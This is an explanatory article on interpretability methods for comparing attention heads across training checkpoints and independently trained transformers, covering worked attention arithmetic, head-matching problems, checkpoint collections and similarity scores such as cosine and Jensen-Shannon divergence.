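# Comparing attention patterns across training checkpoints and independently trained models

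## Attention heads, checkpoints and what can be compared

The transformer, the neural-network architecture behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. For every token, a head computes weights that determine how much it draws on each token it can read. The table of these weights for a given text is the head's attention map, or attention pattern. Anyone with a model's parameters can compute its attention maps, and researchers who study how language models work internally have done so from early on.

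Developers often save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can use these to compare a head's map with the map of the same head earlier in training, or with one from a different model. The main reason to do this is that most findings about heads come from a single trained model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies extending such a finding to other models. The concern has some basis, since van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolyPythias* that repeating a training run with the same code, data and settings but a different seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) can give a noticeably different result.

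### How one head computes its map

Each token has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as a numerical representation of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. An attention head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value for each token. The queries and keys determine how strongly one token attends to another, and the values contain the information the head moves between them.

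Let the rows of Q, K and V be the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and let d be the length of a query or key. The attention map is then

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

The entry of QKᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d stops these scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. A causal mask then sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa have no causal mask, so their attention maps fill the whole square. Finally, the softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so every row sums to 1.

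An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The four tokens are "the cat and the", d is 4, and queries and keys don't depend on word position, so both occurrences of "the" have the same query and the same key.

| Token | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| and | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |

For the last token, the dot products with the four keys are 0, 6, 2 and 0. Dividing them by √4 = 2 gives scores of 0, 3, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each result by their sum, 24.80, gives weights of 0.04, 0.81, 0.11 and 0.04. Repeating these steps for the other tokens completes the map, in which each row contains one token's attention weights over the tokens in the columns.

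| | the | cat | and | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| cat | 0.88 | 0.12 | – | – |
| and | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | – |
| the | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The first and last rows come from the same query but look very different. The first "the" can attend only to itself, and because each row must sum to 1, its attention weight is 1 even though its score is 0.

The head then uses each row as weights to average the values. Suppose "the" has the value (1, 0, 0, 0), "cat" (0, 1, 0, 0) and "and" (0, 0, 1, 0). The last token then receives (0.08, 0.81, 0.11, 0), which is mostly the value of "cat". A fourth matrix, W_O, converts this short vector to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the last token's stream. For all tokens at once, the head's output is A·V·W_O.

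### Where a head attends and what it passes on

A head's weights fall into two parts. W_Q and W_K form the query-key part, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O form the value-output part, which determines what it passes on from there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, derive the split by writing the whole head as one expression. With X for the residual streams of all tokens, the output is A·X·(W_V·W_O). The map A mixes information across tokens, while the product W_V·W_O acts on each token's vector separately. (They leave √d out of their formula, which makes no difference in principle, since the weights can absorb it.)

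In the worked example, changing the value of "cat" to (0, 0, 0, 0) leaves every number in the map the same, but the last token now receives (0.08, 0, 0.11, 0). "Cat" still gets 81% of the head's attention but contributes nothing to the result. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues often plot value-weighted maps, which multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the token it points to.

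"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record all its attention maps, then run again with those maps held fixed. In the simplified, attention-only transformers the paper studies, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, and only what the heads pass on remains to be examined.

The separation holds within one head but not across layers. A head in layer 5 computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that includes the outputs of layers 1 to 4, so the outputs of earlier heads can change where later heads attend. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition or K-composition, depending on whether the earlier output enters through the query or the key. A head's attention map can therefore change between two checkpoints even if its own W_Q and W_K stay the same.

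Attention maps are easier to compare across models than raw weights. The rows and columns of a map stand for the tokens of a text, so two maps of the same sentence have the same axes, whatever the width of the models, as long as both models split the sentence into the same tokens. The individual weights of two separately trained models need not correspond, even if the models work in the same way, because rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves a model's behavior unchanged.

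### Three comparisons

The simplest comparison is between successive checkpoints of one training run. Researchers can also compare a model with a successor made by continual pre-training, which means training the finished model further on new data. Finally, they can compare independently trained models, which start from separate random initialisations but may share the same architecture and data.

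Developers often train further from existing weights as a routine stage of development. For example, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did this with its open model OLMoE. Ai2's *OLMoE 1B 7B 0924*, the model's information page, describes the released version as the checkpoint from step 1,200,000 trained for another 100 billion tokens. The original run also continued for a few checkpoints after that step, which the released version does not build on, so the release contains two short continuations of the same weights.

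Some pairs of runs fall between these categories. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* is a partial rerun of another open model, with the same architecture and untrained starting weights as the official run. The two runs share these weights, so they are not independent in the sense used here. They also do not match exactly, because training on large clusters of processors is not fully deterministic. Both have checkpoints at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so anyone can measure how far they diverge.

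### When a head's number means something

Software identifies each attention head by its layer and its number within that layer, such as layer 3, head 5. Within a training run, head 5 at step 20,000 is a later version of head 5 at step 10,000, because each training step updates the weights in place and never swaps heads. The same is true between a model and its continually pre-trained successor, which starts with the original model's weights in their original positions. However, a matching number doesn't guarantee that the head still does the same job.

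Between independently trained models the number is arbitrary, for a reason that follows from how a layer combines its heads. Textbook descriptions have the layer stack the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into slices, one per head, and show that the product equals a sum:

W_O·[r₁; r₂; …] = W_O¹·r₁ + W_O²·r₂ + …

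Here r₁ is the result of head 1 before the output matrix W_O is applied, W_O¹ is head 1's slice of that matrix, and so on. Because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, swapping two heads within a layer, including their query, key and value weights and their slices of W_O, leaves the layer's output unchanged for every input.

Using single numbers instead of vectors, suppose head 1 has result 2 and slice 10, and head 2 has result 5 and slice 1. The layer adds 2·10 + 5·1 = 25 to the residual stream. If the heads swap places along with their slices, the layer adds 5·1 + 2·10, which is still 25. If the heads swapped but the slices stayed in place, it would add 5·10 + 2·1 = 52, so the model would be different.

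This property is called permutation symmetry. The 160-million-parameter model in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. The heads in each layer can be arranged in 12!, or about 479 million, orders without changing the model's predictions for any text. Random initialisation gives no slot a lasting advantage, so nothing in standard training favours one order over another. Trott concludes that even among models with the same architecture and data, there is no intrinsic reason why head 1 of layer 3 should do the same work each time. A researcher who compares independently trained models head by head must first find out which heads correspond, if any do.

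The symmetry has limits. In models with grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, so one can reorder the heads within a group, or reorder whole groups, but not move a single head to another group. Layer numbers also have more meaning than head numbers, because layers run in sequence and a head moved to an earlier layer would lose access to the output of the layers in between.

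### Three recurrent head types

Some attention maps recur across different models, and researchers have named the heads that produce them. An idealised last row for "the cat and the" is enough to distinguish three of these types.

| Head type | the | cat | and | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Induction head | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head attending to a sink | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

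A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Its map shows a bright line directly below the diagonal, on any text. Trott measures the tendency by averaging the weights on that line:

R = (1/(n−1)) · Σ A(i, i−1), for i from 2 to n

where n is the number of tokens and A(i, i−1) is the weight that token i gives to its predecessor. A perfect previous-token head scores 1. The head in the worked example scores (0.88 + 0.67 + 0.11)/3, or 0.55, although its last row all but ignores the preceding word. A head that spread its attention evenly over the same four tokens would score 0.36, but over a text of 100 tokens only about 0.04. The score is therefore hard to interpret on very short texts.

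An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If "the cat" appeared earlier in the text, then at the next "the" the head attends to "cat" and makes the model more likely to predict it again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties, tested on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to earlier tokens that followed a copy of the current or recent tokens. The second is copying, in which the head's output makes the attended token more likely as the next prediction. The tokens are random to rule out heads that merely attend to words that would plausibly come next in ordinary prose.

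An induction head's attention map is easy to recognise on such a sequence. If a block of 50 random tokens is repeated once, each token in the second copy first appeared 50 places earlier. The head attends to the token that followed that first appearance, 49 places back, which produces a bright line parallel to the diagonal in the second half of the map. The map shows only prefix matching. Copying depends on the value-output part of the head and must be tested separately.

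The usual mechanism combines a previous-token head with an induction head in a later layer. The previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's residual stream. The induction head computes its keys from that information, so the key for "cat" encodes that "the" came before it, and the query for the second "the" matches this key. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones, as expected for a mechanism that needs two layers.

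An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much attention whatever its content. The map of a head that attends to a sink has one bright column, normally at the far left. The softmax gives some reason to expect sinks, since it prevents a head from giving zero weight to every token it can attend to. Elhage and colleagues describe such tokens as a resting position for heads that find no match, and note that their value vectors are small, so the head passes on little information. The induction heads they studied attend to the first token when the text has no repetitions. An induction head and a head that always attends to the sink can therefore produce much the same map until the text repeats itself.

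In "The cat and the", a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, would also put all the weight of the last row on the first "the". Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, separates such cases with 2,000 artificial sequences, each containing a random pair of tokens A and B and, after some filler, a second A. The first token, the earlier A and the B that follows it are therefore in different positions. Xu divides a head's attention to each target position by a baseline for the other positions and assigns the head to the type with the highest ratio, if that ratio exceeds 30. To count towards a model's induction circuit (the set of components that together carry out induction), a head needs a ratio above 50 for induction or above 100 for previous-token attention. Xu assigns these labels from the attention map alone, without the copying test that Olsson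 and colleagues require, so the two definitions may not pick out the same heads.

### Public checkpoint collections

Comparisons across checkpoints depend on the few developers who publish the intermediate states of their models. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, has been the standard collection since 2023. It originally had 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues trained one model of each size on the Pile, a large collection of English texts, and another on a version of it without near-duplicates. Models trained on the same version saw the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model at step 0, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

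PolyPythias adds the independent runs that Pythia lacked. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more seeds at each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, and saved 154 checkpoints for each of the 45 runs. The seed changes both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either. Seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size had sudden spikes in training loss and ended as outliers in accuracy, so they poorly represent ordinary variation between seeds. Earlier collections were narrower. The MultiBERTs include 25 finished BERT models, only five of which have intermediate checkpoints, and another group released ten runs of GPT-2 in two sizes.

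Ai2's OLMo models are larger than the PolyPythias and trained on far more text. In its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), Ai2 reports 3.05 trillion tokens for a model with 16 layers of 16 heads, and promises a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks in a layer, so about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion parameters are active at a time. Muennighoff (2024), in *OLMoE*, announced 244 checkpoints for this model, one every 5,000 steps.

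| Collection | Untrained model included? | First checkpoint after training begins |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | yes | step 1, about 2 million tokens |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | no | step 1,000, about 2 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 1B early training | yes | step 1,000, about 2 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | no | step 5,000, about 20 billion tokens |

The token counts for OLMo 1B and OLMoE come from Xu. For OLMo 1B, an example in Ai2's model card labels step 1,000 with 4 billion tokens, but Xu's figure fits the full run better, which averaged 2.1 million tokens per step (3.05 trillion tokens over 1,454,000 steps).

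These starting points limit what each collection can show. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads rise suddenly in their own models at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If other models follow a similar schedule, OLMoE's first checkpoint comes too late to show this. Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints end at about 1 billion tokens, and only the one at step 2,000 falls inside that window. The rerun of OLMo 2 1B has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000, which is the same spacing as Pythia's at this point, but it adds a second architecture with an untrained starting model. An untrained model is a useful control because the causal mask alone makes the attention maps of untrained heads look similar.

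The collections also differ in more than one way at once. Xu treats OLMo 1B and OLMoE as trained on the same corpus, DCLM, so that comparing them would isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design. But Ai2's card lists Dolma 1.7 as the data for OLMo 1B, and Muennighoff describes a new data mix for OLMoE that builds heavily on DataComp-Baseline. A difference between the two models could therefore come from the data as easily as from the architecture. Newer and larger models have since joined the open collections. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from inside the Olmo team, announced intermediate checkpoints for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

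## Comparing heads by eye: a RoBERTa model and its successors

When developers train an existing model further, each attention head keeps its position, so a researcher can plot its old and new attention maps side by side and look for differences. Qin, Qian and colleagues did this in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) with RoBERTa-base, an encoder model with 125 million parameters in 12 layers of 12 heads. People often fine-tune a released model, which means training it on labelled examples of one task, but the resulting weights become outdated when a new version is released. Qin and colleagues wanted to know whether the old weights could still be useful with the new model, and they compared attention maps to help explain why this might work.

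### The models and the maps

Qin and colleagues trained the official RoBERTa-base on four kinds of text in turn and saved the model after each stage. Each stage took 12,500 steps with batches of 2,048 sequences. As a control, they trained a model of the same design from a new random start, with the same batch size but ten times as many steps as a single stage.

| Model | Starting weights | Training text | Steps | Heads drawn |
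|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | official RoBERTa-base | – | 6 |
| Successor 1 | original | biomedical papers | 12,500 | 6 |
| Successor 2 | successor 1 | Amazon reviews | 12,500 | 6 |
| Successor 3 | successor 2 | computer science papers | 12,500 | 0 |
| Successor 4 | successor 3 | news articles | 12,500 | 0 |
| From scratch | random | Wikipedia and BookCorpus | 125,000 | 3 |

They first fine-tuned the models on CHEMPROT, which involves classifying the relation between a chemical and a protein mentioned in a text. They then picked one CHEMPROT text at random, ran it through each model and plotted the attention among its first 25 tokens.

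The main part of the paper shows maps for head 8 of layer 1, head 10 of layer 4 and head 8 of layer 9, with the original model and its first two successors one above the other. An appendix adds head 10 of layer 2, head 5 of layer 5 and head 10 of layer 7. Only the three heads in the appendix have a map from the model trained from scratch.

In all six cases, Qin and colleagues judged the successors' maps very similar to the original's, while the from-scratch model's maps looked different. They concluded that the corresponding parts of the original and its successors "own similar functionalities", and said this partly explains why old fine-tuned weights still work in a newer model.

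### Interpolating and reusing the weights

Two other tests in the paper compare the models without using attention maps. One of them measures linear mode connectivity, which asks whether a model stays good at a task as its weights move in a straight line from one trained model to another. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned both models on CHEMPROT and then mixed their weights:

θ(μ) = (1 − μ)·θ₀ + μ·θ₁

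Here θ₀ is the full set of weights of the fine-tuned original, θ₁ is that of the other fine-tuned model, and μ runs from 0 to 1. At μ = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two models. They tested the two endpoints and 25 evenly spaced mixtures between them.

Performance dipped only slightly around the midpoint between the original and the first successor, and it made little difference whether the successor had trained for 2,500 or 12,500 steps. Performance fell sharply between the original and the from-scratch model. Qin and colleagues infer that a model and its successor are probably in the same loss basin, a region of weight settings where the error on the task stays low.

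The good result for the successors is informative, because mixing two unrelated sets of weights would normally work badly. The bad result for the from-scratch model is harder to interpret. Head numbers are arbitrary between independently trained models, so even two models that do exactly the same thing can fail this test. In the earlier example, two heads with results 2 and 5 and slices 10 and 1 add 25 to the residual stream in either order. If the attention stays fixed, averaging the weights of the two orderings gives both heads a result of 3.5 and a slice of 5.5, so the layer adds 38.5 instead.

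In the other test, Qin and colleagues took the change that fine-tuning made to the original model's weights and added it to a successor without further training. They also tried this with adapters, small trainable modules that sit inside each layer while the rest of the model stays frozen. During the biomedical stage, they repeated the test every 1,250 steps on CHEMPROT and on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Performance dropped quickly at first, then levelled off well above what the successor achieved with no task training.

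Of the three tests, this one measures function most directly, because it measures what the model gets right. But the baseline is low, as prompting without any training scored only 8.9 out of 100 on CHEMPROT in a separate experiment in the paper. Qin and colleagues also don't report adding the old changes to the from-scratch model, so the test has no control for shared ancestry. And because it scores the whole model, it can't show which heads still have the same function.

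In both tests, the kind of text mattered more than the amount of training. The line between the original and successor 4 had a smaller dip than the line to successor 2, although successor 4 had trained for twice as many steps. Successor 4 also made the best use of the old weights. Qin and colleagues suggest that news articles resemble RoBERTa's original training data more than the other texts do. Successor 2's maps still looked like the original's even though it was not the easiest case for finding a resemblance, which slightly strengthens the evidence from the maps.

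The original model's adapters were also a useful starting point for training new ones. When Qin and colleagues trained adapters for successor 1 on six tasks, the best scores averaged 77.7 from a random start and 79.6 from the original model's adapters for the same task. Starting from adapters for a different type of task gave 78.5, so some of the gain did not depend on matching the task.

### From similar maps to similar function

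The six heads are about 4% of the 144 in RoBERTa-base, and Qin and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. If a tenth of the heads had changed completely, a random sample of six would still include none of them more than half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Heads chosen after looking at the maps could be even less representative, because clear and stable patterns make better illustrations.

The published maps also come from a single text, although a footnote in the paper reports that the results were very consistent across random samples. That text is biomedical, while successor 2 had most recently trained on Amazon reviews, so a head that had changed its behaviour on reviews might look the same on this text. An encoder's heads can also attend to later tokens, and cutting the map off after 25 tokens hides any attention to tokens beyond that point.

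Qin and colleagues give no similarity score, so the result depends on how alike two heatmaps look, and that depends mostly on a few large weights. Suppose one head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to the previous word, while another gives 80% to the first token and 20% to the subject of the sentence. Both heatmaps have the same bright column on the left, and a viewer could easily miss that the other 20% goes to different places.

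Fine-tuning on the same task could also have made the maps more alike. The paper has some evidence against a large effect, because fine-tuning on CHEMPROT changed the weights much less than 2,500 steps of continual pre-training did. But a small change in weights can still alter a particular head, and comparing maps from before fine-tuning would have been a more direct test.

The comparison with the from-scratch model has a more basic problem, which is that it matches heads by position. The appendix shows layer 2 head 10, layer 5 head 5 and layer 7 head 10 for this model, as it does for the others. Matching by position is right for the successors, but the from-scratch model had a separate random start, so its head numbers are arbitrary.

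If the from-scratch model had an exact counterpart for every head of the original, in the same layer but in random order, the chance that a given position held the right counterpart would be 1 in 12. For three heads in three different layers, the chance that none of them matched would be (11/12)³, or about 77%. The mismatch in the appendix would therefore be likely even if the two models had identical sets of heads.

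The two models also differed in their training data and in how long they trained, so a real difference between their heads could come from any of these. To find out whether the from-scratch model lacked the original's attention patterns, Qin and colleagues would have needed to search all of its heads for the closest match. Three pairs of heads are too few to support their claim that independently trained models do not have similar patterns. The evidence that the original and its successors resemble each other is stronger, but it covers only where six heads attended on one text, not what they passed on.

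### The precedent in BERT

Qin and colleagues took their method from *Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2019), which used attention maps to find a faster way of training BERT. Gong and colleagues compared layers within one model, a 12-layer BERT that they trained. They chose one sentence at random and plotted six heads from different layers. Most heads divided their attention between nearby tokens and the special token at the start of the input. Many heads in layers 8, 10 and 12 looked very similar to heads in layers 2, 4 and 6, which suggested to them that these layers had similar functions "to a certain extent". Qin and colleagues drew the same kind of inference about successive models without this qualification.

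*Stacking as Accelerated Gradient Descent* (2024) later described the finding as a remarkable similarity between neighbouring layers, but Gong and colleagues had emphasised the resemblance between the top and bottom of the model. Their conference slides have the word "Similar!" between the high-level and low-level layers.

If most heads in a model share one broad pattern, two heads chosen at random have a fair chance of looking alike. A resemblance between an old head and its successor is then weaker evidence of a specific link between them, unless the old head's map is unusual. A useful control would be to show viewers the successor's map alongside those of its predecessor and several other heads from the original model. If viewers could not pick out the predecessor, the resemblance would be weak evidence of a link to that particular head.

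Besides looking at maps, Gong and colleagues built a deeper BERT by copying all the layers of a trained shallow one and stacking the copies on top. They trained 3 layers for 50,000 steps, doubled them to 6 and trained for another 70,000, then doubled again to 12 and trained for 280,000. This took 338 hours, compared with 441 for ordinary training, and reached a similar final loss. The model also scored slightly higher on GLUE, a collection of language tasks (78.4 against 77.4).

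The saving comes mainly from the early steps, when the model is small and each step takes little compute. Gong and colleagues also tried adding new layers that initially left the model's output unchanged, with and without a little random noise. These models trained more slowly, so copying the layers helped. This doesn't show that upper and lower layers do the same job, because the copies trained for a long time afterward and could have changed. The copies also included the feed-forward parts of each layer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of copying the heads.

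One comparison in the paper is similar to comparing checkpoints. Gong and colleagues plotted six heads of the trained 6-layer model, the copies of those heads in the top half of the new 12-layer model, and the same copies after another 70,000 training steps. Most maps stayed similar after copying, but some heads lost their pattern even though their weights were identical, probably because a copied head receives a residual stream that has already passed through six more layers. After further training, some heads recovered their old patterns and others developed new ones.

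### Looking at one head over many texts

A more recent tool, Anthropic's interactive viewer *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem of relying on one text. It collects a head's attention maps over a broad dataset and groups the examples by their largest attention weight. Users can also plot all heads by measures such as an induction score and pick out unusual ones. Luger and colleagues tried it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 model, including on two heads that earlier Anthropic research had studied in narrow settings.

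One was an early-layer head that the earlier work had linked to line width. In text with line breaks, it attends from one newline to a previous newline and helps the model compute the current line's length. Over the broad dataset, Luger and colleagues found that the head also did two unrelated things. In Haiku 3.5, a year such as 1776 is two tokens, "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also often attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

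Different tokens could in principle have very similar representations in the head, so Luger and colleagues also examined its queries, keys and outputs. They used principal component analysis, which reduces long vectors to the few directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, but together with the attention maps, the plots are fairly strong evidence that this one head performs several functions.

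The other head was first noticed because it selected answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in the broad dataset were multiple-choice questions. In this case the vectors formed one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues think the head has a single, more general function, which is to find earlier content that the model is about to repeat. They are not fully convinced, since they examined only a handful of examples in detail.

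Both cases matter when comparing a model with its successor. If further training removed the year behaviour from the line-width head, maps of text with line breaks could still look the same, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the head had not changed. The CHEMPROT comparison is open to the same error for each of its six heads.

Controlled tests are still needed when the dataset is broad. When Luger and colleagues put each year into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the examples had seemed to show the behaviour for every year from 1000 to 1999. Another head mostly attended between places and people, but they could find no clear rule in its maps. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the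 foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The words alone could not explain this weight, but an earlier head had added information about Zambia to the residual stream at that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Across the other 51 African countries they tried, the median was 0.27. Someone comparing only the attention maps of two checkpoints could not tell whether a change in such a weight came from this head or the earlier one.

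The choice of example texts can also bias a comparison between two models. If a researcher picks the texts on which the original model's head attends most strongly, the maps can reveal behaviours that the successor has lost but may miss ones it has gained. Choosing texts on which either model's head attends strongly would catch both.

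## Measuring similarity and matching heads between models

Qin and colleagues compared attention maps by eye and paired heads by position. Comparing maps quantitatively requires a score for how similar two maps are. For independently trained models, it also requires a rule for matching heads, because their head numbering is arbitrary. The choice of score and matching rule affects the result, and widely used scores can be high for heads that have little in common.

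### Scores that compare maps cell by cell

A simple score is cosine similarity. The researcher flattens each map by writing its rows one after another as a single long vector, then computes

cos(A, B) = Σ A(i, j)·B(i, j) / (√Σ A(i, j)² · √Σ B(i, j)²)

where each sum covers all cells. Attention weights can't be negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, use it to compare heads from independently trained models.

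Three idealised heads with causal maps on four tokens show how the score behaves.

| Row | Previous-token head | First-token head | Uniform head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

The previous-token head and the first-token head match in rows 1 and 2 and differ in rows 3 and 4, so the products of their cells add up to 2. Each map has four weights of 1, so its length is √4 = 2. The cosine is therefore 2/(2·2) = 0.50.

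For the uniform head and either of the others, the products add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08. The squared length of the uniform map is also 2.08, so the cosine is 2.08/(2·√2.08) = 0.72. By this score, the uniform head, which ignores the text and the word order, is more similar to each of the other heads than they are to each other.

Part of the agreement is automatic, because the causal mask forces every head to put a weight of 1 in the first row. Without that row, the scores fall to 0.33 and 0.60.

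The score also depends on prompt length. For n tokens, it is 2/n between the previous-token and first-token heads, and √(Hₙ/n) between the uniform head and either of them, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

| Tokens | Previous-token and first-token heads | Uniform head and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The three heads follow the same rules at every length, but their scores drop as the prompt grows. Bali and colleagues also report lower scores for longer prompts, and suggest that tokens in longer prompts interact in more varied ways. They may be right, but this arithmetic alone can also lower the scores of imperfectly matched heads, so scores from prompts of different lengths are not directly comparable.

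Cosine similarity also gives some rows more influence than others. A row with all its weight on one token has length 1, while a row spread evenly over 100 tokens has length 0.1, so rows with concentrated attention dominate the total. An alternative is to compare the maps row by row and take the average. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, do this with the total variation distance:

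S(A, B) = 1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ ½ · Σⱼ |A(i, j) − B(i, j)|

The part after Σᵢ is the amount of attention that would have to move to turn one row into the other. For example, if two rows are identical except that one has 0.2 more attention on the first token and the other has 0.2 more on the second, the distance between them is 0.2.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is another row-by-row measure. It compares two rows, p and q, with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

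JSD(p, q) = ½ · Σⱼ pⱼ·log₂(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ · Σⱼ qⱼ·log₂(qⱼ/mⱼ)

The result is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that attend to entirely different tokens. The simpler Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σⱼ pⱼ·log(pⱼ/qⱼ), compares p with q directly. Its value depends on which head is p and which is q, and it grows without limit as q's weight on a token that p attends to approaches zero.

| Score on the four-token maps | Previous-token and first-token heads | Uniform head and either of the others |
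|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Cosine without the first row | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1 − total variation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.50 | 0.67 |

None of these scores reflects what a head passes on or how far back in the text it attends. By these measures, a head that attends two tokens back is no more similar to a previous-token head than one that attends 40 tokens back, although the two-back and previous-token heads produce neighbouring diagonal lines on their attention maps.

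### Entropy and template scores

Other measures reduce each map to one number and compare the numbers. The entropy of a row, −Σⱼ aⱼ·log₂ aⱼ, measures how widely the head spreads its attention. It is 0 if all the weight is on one token and log₂ k if the weight is spread evenly over k tokens. On the four-token maps, the uniform head averages 1.15 bits, while the previous-token and first-token heads both score 0. Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens receive the attention, so it can't distinguish these two heads.

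Template scores measure how closely a map fits a known pattern. One example is the mean attention to the previous token, introduced earlier. On the four-token maps, it is 0.33 for the first-token head and 0.36 for the uniform head. These values are close even though the maps are very different, because the score uses only the entries just below the diagonal.

Trott compares seeds using a template score for previous-token attention, taking the highest score among all of a model's heads at each checkpoint. This avoids having to match heads between models. However, the maximum doesn't show how many heads have the pattern, or whether the same head scores highest throughout training.

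A template can also be a whole map, as in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which compares the attention profiles of heads in 17 models with two fixed templates, one for repetition and one for novelty. A correlation of at least 0.50 counts as a match. The study also groups each model's 20 top-ranked heads by their similarity to one another, without using the templates. The heads found in these two ways overlapped by about 0.74 on average, and for each template the two sets were identical in only 4 of the 17 models, so a head's label depends partly on the procedure.

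The correlation in that study is Pearson's r, which is the cosine after subtracting each vector's mean. With causal maps, r depends on whether the masked cells are included. For the previous-token and first-token heads on four tokens, r is 0.17 over the ten unmasked cells. Including the six masked cells, which are 0 in every causal map, raises it to 0.33 but doesn't change the ordinary cosine.

### Shared attention sinks

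Two heads can also look alike because both rest on the same attention sink. Suppose each gives a share s of its attention to the first token and the rest to a single other token, which is different for each head. The cosine of the two rows is

s²/(s² + (1 − s)²)

If s is 0.8, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, and if s is 0.9, it is 0.99. The heads score nearly as high as identical ones, although they agree only on the sink. The sink also makes their heatmaps look alike, because it appears as a bright column in both.

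Squaring makes the effect worse because it increases the influence of large weights. With s at 0.8, total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence both give a similarity of 0.80, which still mostly reflects the sink.

One remedy is to delete the sink's column and rescale each row to sum to 1, which lowers the similarity in the example to 0. But if a head puts 99% of its attention on the sink, rescaling multiplies the other 1% by 100, and differences too small to affect the model can dominate the score. It is safer to report the score with and without the column and to set aside heads with almost no attention outside the sink.

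The choice of prompt can make attention sinks more or less prominent. The configuration files published by Bali and colleagues add a start token to each prompt by default, which gives every head a natural sink.

### Models with different tokenisers

Cell-by-cell scores only work on two maps with the same rows and columns. If one model splits "interpretability" into two tokens and another splits it into three, their maps of the same sentence have different sizes. Even if the sizes happen to match, the cells may refer to different pieces of text.

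When two models tokenize text differently, researchers can use only the texts that both split in the same way, although this excludes many long and unusual words. They can also merge tokens into words. They add the weights on a word's pieces to get the attention to that word, so weights of 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.5. They average the rows of its pieces to get the attention from that word. Each row of the merged map still sums to 1.

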